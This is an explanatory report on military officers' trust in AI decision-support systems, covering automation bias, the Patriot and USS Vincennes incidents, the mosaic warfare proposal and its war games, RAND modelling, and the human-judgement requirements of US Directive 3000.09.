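# Officers' trust in AI for military decisions and human oversight of AI-made strategy

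## AI advice to commanders and how trust in it is measured

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends an assessment, a target or a plan, which a human may accept or reject. Armed forces use such systems to search drone footage for vehicles, propose targets, plan supply routes and draft operations. Formally, an officer makes the decision.

An officer who accepts every recommendation from an AI system provides no check on it, while one who rejects them all gets no use out of it. Researchers and defence ministries therefore study what raises officers' trust in AI, whether human oversight of the system changes that trust, and whether officers who trust a system make better decisions with it.

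### From sensor data to a plan

Commanders used computers to help make decisions long before machine learning. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such a program follows a fixed rule, so the same inputs always produce the same answer. A machine-learning system takes its rules from patterns in large amounts of past data, and its users often cannot trace how an input led to an output.

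Nadibaidze and colleagues sort the systems into those that describe a situation, those that predict what will happen, and those that prescribe what to do. A single product may do all three in sequence. For example, a brigade staff may want to know what is on the far side of a river. Software labels the vehicles in drone and satellite images, matches them with intercepted radio traffic and puts the result on a map. It then uses earlier movements to estimate where the enemy column will be by morning. Finally, it proposes several courses of action, which are alternative plans, each with its own units, routes and weapons. The staff amends them and the commander picks one.

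Errors made early in this chain carry over into the later steps. If the software mislabels a fuel truck as an armoured vehicle, every plan will contain that mistake, and the commander comparing the plans may never look at the original picture.

Military writers usually describe decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised. Armed forces want AI mainly because it shortens the loop. The best-known American military AI programme, Project Maven, began in 2017 because analysts were watching drone video by eye and could not keep up. By 2019 US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than four million hours of video.

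Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, reviewed mostly American systems and found several vendors each selling a single tool that combines mapping forces, planning and forecasting. They worry most about tools built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, because a conversational interface encourages officers to ask for things that nobody has tested. Research on trust gives this worry some support. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, a guide for people who test US defence systems, report that once users trust a machine, their trust can extend to behaviour they have never seen. An officer who has watched a tool find tanks correctly for a month may well believe its forecast of what the enemy general intends.

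### Tactical, operational and strategic advice

In military doctrine, the tactical level of war is the single fight, the operational level is the campaign that links fights together, and the strategic level is the choice of war aims and the means to reach them. Nadibaidze and colleagues place AI for selecting weapons and providing real-time battlefield information at the tactical level, AI for detecting and ranking targets mostly at the operational level, and AI for simulation and early warning of attack at the strategic level. When they wrote in September 2024, most reported uses were tactical or operational, and few details of strategic uses were public.

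AI advice is harder to check at higher levels of command, partly because relevant data is scarcer. Developers can collect many pictures of trucks, but Probasco and colleagues point out that there are at most hundreds of uprisings on which to train a forecasting system. Enemies also hide the capabilities that matter most. The researchers compare this with the weather, which forecasters can predict reliably only about a week ahead, even though it obeys known physical laws and instruments record it everywhere.

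Feedback also becomes scarcer as decisions move from tactics to strategy. After a strike, a drone can check whether the building held what the software indicated. A commander who chooses one of three campaign plans never learns how the other two would have gone. A government that goes to war on a forecast sees one result, years later, that many other causes have also shaped. The harm from a mistake grows too, from hitting the wrong target to fighting the wrong war, although a single tactical error can have strategic consequences. Only the time available to question a recommendation improves, since a gunner may have seconds while a cabinet often has weeks.

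Better software will not remove all of the uncertainty. Probasco and colleagues use the example of a fair coin. A thousand tosses will show that heads comes up half the time but will not help anyone predict the next toss. An opponent's next move is unpredictable in somewhat the same way, so they care about how a display words its forecasts. "A 90% chance of an uprising" gives the officer only a conclusion. If the display instead states that unrest followed within some number of weeks in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, the officer can ask, for example, how many cases there were and how closely they resemble the present one.

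Nobody can decide how far to trust a system without some idea of how often it is right. Testers can measure how often a system recognises vehicles correctly, but there is rarely a comparable figure for campaign plans. Probasco and colleagues cite a literature review which found that few tactical or operational models, other than those based on physics, had ever been adequately validated.

### The human in, on or off the loop

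A human is *in the loop* when a person must approve each action before it happens. A human is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself and a person watches and can intervene. A human is *off the loop* when nobody approves or supervises the machine's actions. The terms originated with weapons. For example, a human is on the loop when the US Army's Patriot missile battery runs in automatic mode, selecting and engaging incoming missiles under human supervision. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied aircrew. According to Razin and Alexander, the operators had both the time and the means to examine the tracks, stop the launch or destroy the interceptors in flight. They did not, because they had been trained to trust the system and not to question it.

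A decision-support system keeps a human in the loop almost by definition, since it only makes recommendations. But Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that having a person in or on the loop guarantees no particular quality of involvement, and that the arrangement is seldom one officer using one system. Several systems feed one another, different people handle different stages, and the person who gives final approval may be a "rubber stamp". The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's authority, not whether they have the time, information or standing to refuse a recommendation.

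*Human oversight* is a wider term that covers all the arrangements people use to check, approve, correct or stop what an AI system recommends or does. Its purposes range from catching errors to keeping someone legally accountable.

### Trust, support and reliance

*Trust* is an attitude, a person's willingness to use a system because they expect it to perform reliably. *Support* is approval of a system's adoption, and an officer can give it without trusting the system, for instance because a rival army is buying the same thing. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the system's advice, and it can also occur without trust. Razin and Alexander describe operators who rely on a machine because they have more work than they can handle, and experiments suggesting that people in a stressful emergency will follow a robot they do not believe to be competent.

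None of these is a fact about the machine. *Trustworthiness*, the quality that would justify trust, belongs to a particular system on a particular task. Razin and Alexander describe a system that is 93 percent accurate at something other than what its operator needs or thinks it is doing. That system is unsuitable for that operator and task, however accurate it is.

*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. JFAC, a US defence body concerned with hardware and software assurance, similarly defines it as an alignment between one party's willingness to trust and the other's trustworthiness. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testing during development, lists calibrated trust among the areas that testers should cover.

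A high trust score is therefore not necessarily a good result. If officers gave two target-recognition systems the same average score of eight out of ten, but one was right 95% of the time and the other 60%, their trust would be reasonable for the first system and too high for the second. The questionnaire would not show the difference. A fall in trust can also be an improvement. Razin and Alexander note that when a poorly performing system is open about how it works, users trust it less, as they should. They advise against designing systems to maximise trust, and add that vendors have an interest in doing so.

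### Ways of measuring

Most studies measure trust with questionnaires, in which people rate statements about a system and the researcher averages the ratings. Razin and Alexander count more than 60 published questionnaires, or scales, for trust in automated systems, which vary widely in how well they have been validated. Some scales give a single number for whether a person trusts the system, while others separately measure the grounds of trust, such as the system's competence and its conformity with law and ethics, which helps explain why the person does or doesn't trust it. Researchers can pause a task several times to give a short scale and track changes, but they have to wait until the task is over to give a long one. All scales are limited because people can only report what they are aware of.

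Survey experiments can also show what causes officers' answers to change. The researcher writes several versions of a system's description and assigns them to officers at random. Half might read that a human approves every action, and the other half that the machine acts alone. Because the assignment is random, a difference in average trust between the groups comes from the wording. A *conjoint experiment* varies many features of the description at once and estimates how much each one changes the answer. Survey experiments suit systems that do not exist yet and senior officers who can spare only an hour. However, the officers read only a description and never see the system fail, so researchers can learn what makes AI acceptable to them but not whether their trust is calibrated.

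Behavioural tests measure whether people act on a system's advice. Participants do a task whose right answer the experimenter knows, such as telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. They make a judgement, receive advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong, and may then change their answer. The experimenter counts how often they follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice. A comparison group that works without advice shows which mistakes people would have made anyway. West Point cadets and Israeli military personnel have both taken part in tests of this general kind. The weakness of these tests is that participants know nobody will die if they get it wrong. Razin and Alexander recommend combining questionnaires with behavioural or physiological measures, to find out whether people who say they trust a system also act as if they do.

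### A trust questionnaire in the field

The most sustained American attempt to build a military measure of trust is the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), which the Pentagon's research office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up in 2023. No established standards for testing calibrated trust in AI existed at the time, according to Carnegie Mellon's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*. An Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey took on the work involving armed systems.

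*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the laboratory measured soldiers' trust. Existing scales had mostly drawn on civilians, or on young personnel with little operational experience, and their general wording missed what soldiers worry about in battle. The team consulted experts at West Point, the US Army's academy, and wrote questions comparing the machine with a "battle buddy". The questions covered whether it would give proper covering fire, guard a flank, stay concealed, avoid shooting its own side, and carry out an order to kill without constant supervision. Soldiers answered using a five-point scale, true or false, and their own words.

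The researchers then used their measures with 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events. Thirteen soldiers took part in a table-top war game, and ten watched demonstrations of munition-dropping drones. Twenty-six fought in a virtual environment, 18 in mock battles between units, and 23 in an exercise that linked new sensors and weapons in one network. The other 24 handled armed drones or a four-legged armed robot on a range. Most of the work concerned these machines. Only the networked exercise also included AI software for planning missions, the part closest to a staff officer's job.

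Two features of the design matter for calibration. In the mock battles, 11 members of one platoon answered before training, after training, after the platoon's missions and again after the company's, so the researchers could follow trust as experience grew. On the range, three groups used drones that performed with differing success, and calibrated trust should differ between those groups. Equipment failures provided some unplanned evidence as well. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken, and the robot malfunctioned before two of its six operators could finish a round of practice.

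Mezzacappa and colleagues also checked the questionnaire itself using factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. If a scale measures trust, the groups should correspond to recognisable parts of trust. The analysis covered three of the events, with 67 soldiers in total, which is a small sample for this technique. It found four groups. One concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, another its danger or negligence, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because its questions were positive statements about trust, yet they counted negatively. The team concluded that this version of the questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust, and partly blamed confusing questions and questions that asked two things at once.

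The team deserves credit for publishing this, and it is a reason to be careful with trust scores in general. Even with expert advice, real equipment and soldiers who had just used it, the team could not be sure what its scores measured. A survey that asks officers one or two questions about their trust in a system they have only read about has no obvious way to do better.

### Two ways of being wrong

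*Automation bias* means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) stress that it can cause even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, or preferring a human source that is no better.

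An invented example shows how the two trade off. A system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. Officer A accepts all 100. Officer B accepts 60 and rejects 40, including eight of the ten wrong ones.

| Outcome | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 90 | 58 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 | 2 |
| Right advice rejected | 0 | 32 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 0 | 8 |

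If every error loses one point, A loses 10 points and B loses 34. A is much the better officer, and B's caution wastes good advice. This scoring might suit software that sorts photographs for a later, more careful look. If the advice concerns air strikes, and accepting a wrong recommendation loses ten points while rejecting a right one still loses one, A loses 100 points and B loses 52 (20 for the two bad strikes and 32 for the missed opportunities). B is then the better officer. The two score equally when the penalty for a wrong acceptance is four times the penalty for a wrong rejection.

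B's ability to spot wrong recommendations matters as much as the stakes. If B had rejected 40 recommendations at random, they would on average have included only four of the wrong ones and 36 of the right ones. With ten points lost for accepting a wrong recommendation and one for rejecting a right one, B would then lose 96 points, barely fewer than A, and an officer who switched the system off and rejected everything would lose only 90. For the same reason, calibration cannot simply mean accepting 90 percent of the advice of a system that is right 90 percent of the time. An officer who did so at random would make 18 errors on average, compared with ten for the officer who accepted everything.

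The calculation requires knowing which recommendations were right and how much harm each error does. Researchers can arrange that in a laboratory. In a campaign, the officer often finds out late or never, and the two kinds of error may harm different people, since a missed target may harm the officer's own troops and a wrong one may harm civilians.

### The USS Vincennes

Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who trusted a system that was wrong, the crew of the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes went against one that was right. On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed their course, speed and height. Aegis was not AI in the present sense and recommended nothing, but the crew had much the same task of reading a machine's output under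 pressure.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the minutes before the shootdown from the ship's data tapes. A crewman picked up an identification signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. His equipment was still pointing at the airfield the airliner had just left, so the signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there. From then on, the men around him took the contact for a fighter. As it came closer, one of them repeatedly reported that it was losing height and gaining speed. The Aegis data showed it climbing steadily, and it had reached nearly 13,000 feet when the ship fired its first missile. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the reports on without looking at the display in front of him, which would have contradicted them. The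 captain had less than five minutes to decide after first learning of the aircraft, and he was fighting the boats for most of that time.

Navy medical specialists consulted by the investigators suggested that the crew had expected an attack and unconsciously distorted the data to fit it, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The investigating admiral thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last of the false reports might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that a correct altitude would have settled the question in the time left.

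The case fits algorithm aversion only loosely, because the men believed one another without checking, and nobody on board had decided that Aegis was unreliable. The equipment was also partly at fault. The large screens that the captain used could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended a better display. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, counts the Vincennes among cases in which the choices of procurement officials and contractors contributed to the danger. Aegis could give an aircraft's altitude correctly but could not identify its type, so the crew had to work out whose aircraft it was.

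## Mosaic warfare and the case for machine-built plans

The Vincennes carried its radar, command centre and missiles in one hull. Mosaic warfare is a proposal to spread such functions across many cheaper units, often uncrewed, and to recombine them for each task. Its proponents think there would be too many possible combinations for a human staff to handle, so they want software to draft the plans and commanders to choose among them.

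### Tiles and puzzle pieces

The idea of mosaic warfare came from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for "Mosaic Warfare"* (2017), DARPA argued that stealth aircraft, precision munitions and advanced satellites were losing their value because rivals could obtain comparable technology, much of it on the open market. New weapons also took so long to develop, sometimes decades, that they could be obsolete before delivery. Relying on one aircraft to do everything also made it a serious loss if an enemy shot it down.

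According to *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018), the term was coined by Tom Burns and Dan Patt, then the director and deputy director of the DARPA office behind the proposal. Burns compared existing weapons to jigsaw pieces, which each fit in only one place, whereas a mosaic tile can go anywhere. In one of his examples, a drone or ground robot travels ahead of the main force, spots an enemy tank, and passes the coordinates back to a launcher in the rear, which fires without seeing the target. In another, four F-16s face four enemy fighters, and the US Air Force sends four expendable drones with different sensors and weapons ahead of the F-16s. The enemy pilots then have to make sense of eight aircraft.

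The fullest account is *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank. Clark, Patt and Schramm proposed that US forces stop trying to win mainly by destroying enemy units and instead give enemy commanders more problems at once than they can handle. In terms of Boyd's loop, they want to disrupt the enemy's orientation. Satellites and commercial sensors make it almost impossible to hide, so the enemy will see the American units, but it should struggle to tell which drone is a scout, which is a decoy, and what the whole group is about to do.

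DARPA sponsored the study and Patt had helped invent the concept, so Clark and colleagues are advocates, though they are frank about its limits. They do not want to scrap the existing force. A frigate with several uncrewed vessels might replace a group of three destroyers in some places, but large crewed ships would still suit long patrols and reassure allies. For their war games, they built the mosaic force with about $100 billion of the $2.3 trillion in procurement spending projected up to 2035.

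### Why a staff could not do the planning

Patt told Magnuson that linking every sensor to every decision-maker and every weapon creates "thousands upon thousands of connections". For example, suppose a force has 10 sensors, 5 command posts and 10 weapons, and any of them can work together. A strike needs one of each, so there are 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 possible chains from detection to strike. One extra sensor adds 50 chains, and one extra command post adds 100. Doubling the original number of each kind of unit gives 4,000 chains, eight times as many.

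The number of possible plans grows much faster when the force attacks several targets at once. If each unit can serve only one target at a time, the chain assigned to the first target leaves 9 sensors, 4 command posts and 9 weapons, which can form 324 chains for the second. Two targets therefore allow 500 × 324, or 162,000, possible plans.

| Targets attacked at once | Possible plans |
|---|---|
| 1 | 500 |
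| 2 | 162,000 |
| 3 | 31,104,000 |
| 4 | 3,048,192,000 |

A staff looking at one plan per second would need 360 days to see every plan for three targets. Three destroyers that each fight with their own equipment could divide the same targets in only six ways.

This overstates the difficulty, because most of the combinations are useless. The sensor may be out of range, for example, or the radio may not reach the launcher. Staffs never examine every combination, since experience and doctrine lead them quickly to a few sensible ones. Clark and colleagues reply that this habit makes American plans predictable. Software could consider combinations that no staff would think of, including some that look less likely to succeed but might work because the enemy does not expect them.

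The number of possible plans is a problem for software too. A detailed simulation that takes minutes to run is too slow for a decision due in seconds, so the researchers suggest using machine learning to predict quickly how each plan would turn out. They acknowledge that users cannot easily trace these predictions back to the data. The large number of options, which rules out a human planner, therefore also favours the kind of software that humans find hardest to check.

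### Human command and machine control

Clark and colleagues divide the work as follows:

1. The commander decides on an overall approach, within the intent of more senior commanders, and enters the tasks into a computer. The entries include an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness. In the war games they also covered priority, timing, place and acceptable risk.
2. The software identifies the units that the commander can currently communicate with, and the commander picks those it may use.
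3. The software invites these units to bid for the tasks. Each replies with such details as its position, condition and capabilities. The researchers compare this to a ride-hailing app, which looks for a suitable car near the passenger.
4. The software assembles the bids into groups of units, simulates what they might do, and proposes one or more courses of action.
5. The commander chooses one. If none fits the intended approach, the commander changes the tasks or the available units and runs the software again.
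6. The staff sends out the orders, or in a later version the software does so itself. Units report back when they finish or when something unforeseen happens, such as the appearance of an unknown enemy force.

The researchers call this "human command and machine control". In their proposal, the software only predicts how to carry out tasks that a person has set. The researchers do not propose a system that decides what the tasks should be, writes its own orders and approves its own plan, which they class as general AI.

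The commander is in the loop at step 5, but controls the plan mostly by setting the inputs and choosing among the software's proposals. Clark and colleagues expect commanders to scrutinise proposals closely at first and to accept them more readily as the software builds a record of success. Whether that trust would be calibrated depends on the record and on how closely the next war resembles the situations in it.

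The proposal matters most for junior officers. When jamming cuts them off from their superiors, the US military expects them to act on their own initiative, a principle known as mission command. They have no planning staff, and the researchers fear that they would decide badly or fall back on tactics the enemy knows. The software would do the work of a planning staff, but the officers who relied on it most would have the fewest people around to find flaws in its plans.

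### The CSBA war games

Clark and colleagues ran three war games set around 2035. In the first, US forces evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and supported its government against an attempt to overthrow it. In the second, they confronted a regional power that was attacking its neighbours. In the third and hardest, they attacked a network of enemy radars and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya. In each game, a traditional team planned much as US staffs do today. A mosaic team used small units and a simplified imitation of the planning software, which offered three courses of action per turn. The two teams' forces had roughly equal overall capability.

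Both teams in the third game wanted to attack in many places at once. The traditional team lost so many of its few, expensive units that it had to take on its objectives one at a time, and it never finished. The mosaic team reached its objectives after two of the three phases. It lost more units than the traditional team, but its losses cost less than a third as much. The mosaic team also planned faster and more consistently, and its members saw the software's proposals as "85 percent solutions" that they only had to refine. The traditional team spent so long on its fifth turn that it had no time to plan a sixth.

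These results do not show how much of the advantage came from the software. Unlike the traditional team, the mosaic team had small units, planning software and more people. A fairer test would include a traditional force with the software and a mosaic force without it. Clark and colleagues concede that the traditional team might have planned faster with a simulation tool, and that the mosaic team may have managed more tasks because it had more people. In the third game, the traditional team temporarily narrowed the gap in the number of simultaneous actions by leaving more of the detail to subordinate units, which required no new technology.

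The researchers also assumed that the hardest engineering problems had been solved: supply, communications, autonomous vehicles and the planning software itself. Nobody played the enemy, whose moves came from a script that the organisers adjusted when they thought the American moves called for it. The games therefore didn't test the central claim, that a mosaic force confuses enemy commanders. The researchers did score each group of units for complexity, using the natural logarithm of the number of chains it could form (the 500 chains above would score 6.2). Mosaic groups scored far higher, but the score depends only on the number of chains and doesn't measure their effect on the enemy.

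One hypothesis was that commanders could come to trust machine-made plans, and the players did accept most of them quickly. Clark and colleagues partly attribute this to the crudeness of the game. The imitation software modelled so little that players tended to accept its proposals "without significant question or analysis". When players did ask how an unusual combination would work, the software could not explain it. The rules also discouraged refusal, because a commander who disliked all three plans could not write a fourth and had to change the tasks and try again. Each plan also came with a single score for merit, which teams used to choose between plans even though it did not truly measure what the force could do. The games therefore provide some evidence of reliance but none of calibrated trust, since nobody planted bad plans to see whether the players would reject them.

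### Games with a live enemy

Two other series of games had people on both sides. Students at Marine Corps University played them with Army reservists, according to Jensen and Paschkewitz (2019), in an article also titled *Mosaic Warfare*. Paschkewitz had managed the CSBA study for DARPA, so this account also comes from inside the programme.

In the first series, an American battalion had to delay a force five times its size. Players fought six games with the battalion's normal equipment and six with a mosaic force of comparable power, half of it uncrewed. The mosaic players sent drones ahead to surround and wear down the enemy, and each time they broke its formation into pieces they could defeat separately. Jensen and Paschkewitz do not report how the normal battalion fared, so readers cannot tell how much the new equipment helped.

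The second series was a tournament of 30 one-hour games in a city, where teams of two to five officers also had to manage jamming and their own radio signals. Many teams could not cope with the extra drones and signals, even with prototype planning tools. Those that failed to exploit the new equipment returned to conventional tactics and lost heavily in fights over buildings. The teams that used it best usually included a specialist in communications or electronic warfare. Officers therefore still had to understand what their units were doing, even with automated planning.

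### Lushenko's second meaning

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College gave the term "mosaic warfare" a different meaning in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies...* (2023). He sorted military AI by the level of decision it serves and by whether people or machines oversee it. At the tactical level, he called human-overseen AI "centaur warfare" and machine-overseen AI "minotaur warfare". At the strategic level, he called human-overseen AI "mosaic warfare" and machine-overseen AI "singleton warfare". His examples of mosaic warfare include software that forecasts an enemy's moves, identifies the most feasible strategy, or adapts supply to a long campaign.

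| | Clark and colleagues | Lushenko |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine proposes | Which units to combine for a task, and how | Forecasts, strategies and ways to support them |
| Level of decision | Tactical and operational | Strategic |
| Who sets the strategy | The commander | People, with a machine's advice |
| Need for many small units | Essential | None |

The new use has some basis in DARPA's own language, which in 2017 included "highly complex, strategic moves", and Lushenko also writes of presenting an enemy with several dilemmas at once. But asking software for advice on war aims and letting it combine drones are separate choices, and a state could do either without the other.

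The officers in Lushenko's survey trusted mosaic warfare, meaning AI that helps to make strategy under human oversight, more than singleton warfare. This doesn't show whether they would let software assemble a strike from other people's drones, as in DARPA's concept of the same name. Their views on centaur warfare are a better guide to that, because in the CSBA proposal a commander approves the machine's battlefield plans. If the software later sends orders to crewed units by itself, the proposal moves some way towards minotaur warfare.

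The confusion also does harm in the other direction. The CSBA games at least suggest that software can speed up the assembly of forces, and engineers can check part of its work by testing whether a drone had the range or a radio link held, but this doesn't support letting software recommend a war aim. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that AI cannot reliably supply the understanding and judgement behind strategic decisions. That is a serious objection to mosaic warfare in Lushenko's sense, but it mostly doesn't apply to the CSBA version, which leaves those judgements to the commander.

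### Objections to the CSBA proposal

The most obvious weakness is communications. A destroyer's radar is connected to its missiles by cable, but a drone needs a radio link to a launcher a hundred miles away, and an enemy can jam it. Clark and colleagues answer that their design allows for jamming. Commanders would control only the units they could reach, units would relay messages to one another, and those that lost contact would predict what the others were doing. This is a sensible way to organise a damaged network, but the units still need compatible equipment. Magnuson reported that in 2018 the two most advanced US fighters, the F-22 and the F-35A, could not share data with each other without giving away their positions. The CSBA games included jamming but assumed that every unit in the mosaic force was compatible.

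An enemy can also use deception. The software plans against the enemy that the commander describes, so a commander fooled by decoys will get a plan suited to the wrong situation. Past data may not help much. Clark and colleagues note that models for jamming air defence radars would have few examples to learn from, some of them possibly from simulated radars. In their games, players could change the estimate of enemy strength and see how the plans changed. This check is useful when a commander doubts the estimate, but it does little against a decoy that nobody suspects.

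American deception may also fail. In the city tournament, Jensen and Paschkewitz found that decoys and false signals failed when the enemy players did not understand the signals or report them accurately. Clark and colleagues also admit that an enemy might see a force designed to be hard to read as preparing to attack, or as weak, and strike first. For that reason, they would keep some familiar ships and formations visible.

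The objection most relevant to oversight is that commanders may be unable to examine the plans they approve. An unusual plan is valuable because the enemy does not expect it, but for the same reason an officer's experience gives little help in judging it. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that time pressure, mental limits and opaque software can together leave people with little influence over decisions that are formally theirs. CSBA's answer is that the software should explain its plans by showing how the units would move, which links they need and what each one contributes. Players asked for these explanations, which would help, but officers need time to read them. Clark and colleagues say that repeatedly revising a plan could use up some of the speed that mosaic warfare offers, but they give no figure for how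 much of the advantage would remain if a commander reviewed plans carefully.

### Tests by RAND

The think tank RAND tested parts of the concept mathematically. *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) used a classic problem in which two players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. To see why divisible forces help, suppose there are three battlefields and each side has a strength of six, but one side can move only in blocks of three. If that side sends a block to each of two battlefields chosen at random, an opponent with six single units can send four to one battlefield and one to each of the others. The opponent then has a two-thirds chance of winning two of the battlefields.

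Grana and colleagues found that this kind of advantage shrinks as the forces grow. This makes sense because a large army can divide itself finely even in blocks. The advantage lasts at any size when units have several capabilities and these have different effects on different battlefields. Their model leaves out most of what happens in a war, and they call for more realistic versions.

A second RAND study, *Modeling Rapidly Composable, Heterogeneous, and Fractionated Forces* (2021), simulated units attacking targets. Splitting capabilities among small units sped up attacks on simple targets. It helped against targets that required many capabilities only when the units were well coordinated. This supports the CSBA argument that the small units need good control. A mosaic force with poor planning software might therefore do worse than the ships and aircraft it replaced.

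### What the US military had taken up by 2026

The idea of dispersed forces has spread furthest, and it did not depend on DARPA. The Army, Navy and Marine Corps already had concepts for fighting in scattered groups when the CSBA study appeared, although Clark and colleagues complained that the money still went to a small number of large platforms. Then, in August 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous systems within two years. In 2025 the Air Force began flying prototypes of drones that will accompany crewed fighters, much as in Burns's example.

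Progress on linking the weapons and sensors of all the military services is harder to judge. The Pentagon has worked for years on a network to do this, and Federal News Network reported that DARPA hoped the network would use mosaic methods within about five years. Engineers would have to assemble the early versions by hand.

AI itself has become common in the department. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a rapid expansion that includes GenAI.mil, a platform offering AI tools across the force. These general-purpose assistants are very different from software that collects bids from drones and builds a strike out of them. The Air Force has tested software that drafts plans for human staffs, but there is little public sign that any service has adopted the whole CSBA procedure or written it into doctrine.

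Purchasing rules are one likely reason. A mosaic force needs a steady supply of new and varied units during a conflict. RAND ran a policy game in which participants tried to buy such a force under the Pentagon's existing rules. *Acquiring a Mosaic Force* concludes that the Pentagon's faster routes are mostly exceptions to its normal process, and that buying an entire force would probably be too slow to keep up with operations.

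## What human oversight is meant to achieve: the US weapons directive and international texts

A force like the one CSBA proposed would have to comply with the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons as well as its purchasing rules. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the first version of that policy, issued in 2012. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

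The US directive allows a weapon to select and attack targets without a human in the loop if senior officials are satisfied with its design, its testing and the training of its operators.

### Who reviews which weapons

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on a particular formation of enemy tanks chosen by its operator is therefore semi-autonomous. A drone sent to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank does not count as a specific group. The Patriot battery in automatic mode is also autonomous, even with a crew watching, because it can fire without their input.

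Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
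| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that operators can exercise it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

Weapons exempt from this review include all semi-autonomous weapons, and supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or drones by firing at objects such as incoming missiles. A weapon that has passed needs a new review if engineers substantially change its algorithms, or if commanders want to use it in very different surroundings or against different targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

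The public knows little about how the review works in practice. Breaking Defense (2023) reasoned that either no proposed weapon had yet needed the review or any that did had received a waiver. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon was still not discussing individual reviews in October 2023.

The directive does not define "appropriate levels" either. The Arms Control Association and Human Rights Watch (2023) both pointed out that the 2023 version left the phrase as unclear as before. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that changing the phrase would have been a significant step, because it had been central to the American position at the United Nations. The directive also binds only the Department of Defense. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*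 observes that it does not cover the CIA, which has helped to conduct armed drone operations abroad.

### Software that only recommends

The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". But it covers some software that only makes recommendations, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that point out possible targets to an operator or rank the targets already selected. A tank's gunsight that draws a box around an enemy vehicle is part of a weapon, so it is subject to the general requirements on testing, training and understandable controls, though not to the senior review.

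It is harder to tell whether the directive covers a headquarters program that merges drone footage with radio intercepts to produce a list of targets. The program fires nothing, so on an ordinary reading it falls outside the directive. But the directive relies on the Pentagon's dictionary to define "weapon system", and that definition includes a weapon's related equipment, so a lawyer could argue that a program wired directly to launchers is part of the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends resolving this by treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system itself.

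The US directive clearly does not cover software that drafts a campaign plan or recommends a war aim. It therefore does not require senior review of mosaic warfare in Lushenko's sense, which is AI-made strategy under human oversight. The directive would also not cover the CSBA planning software while it only proposed plans. If the software later chose targets and sent armed drones to attack them without an operator's decision, the software and drones together would probably count as an autonomous weapon.

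Other Pentagon rules do cover advisory software. In 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for AI in general. Four require staff to remain responsible for AI, understand it well enough, test it for clearly defined uses, and be able to switch it off. The fifth concerns unintended bias. Unlike the directive, the principles do not require two rounds of approval by named officials. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described an October report by a congressional watchdog which found that Pentagon AI projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

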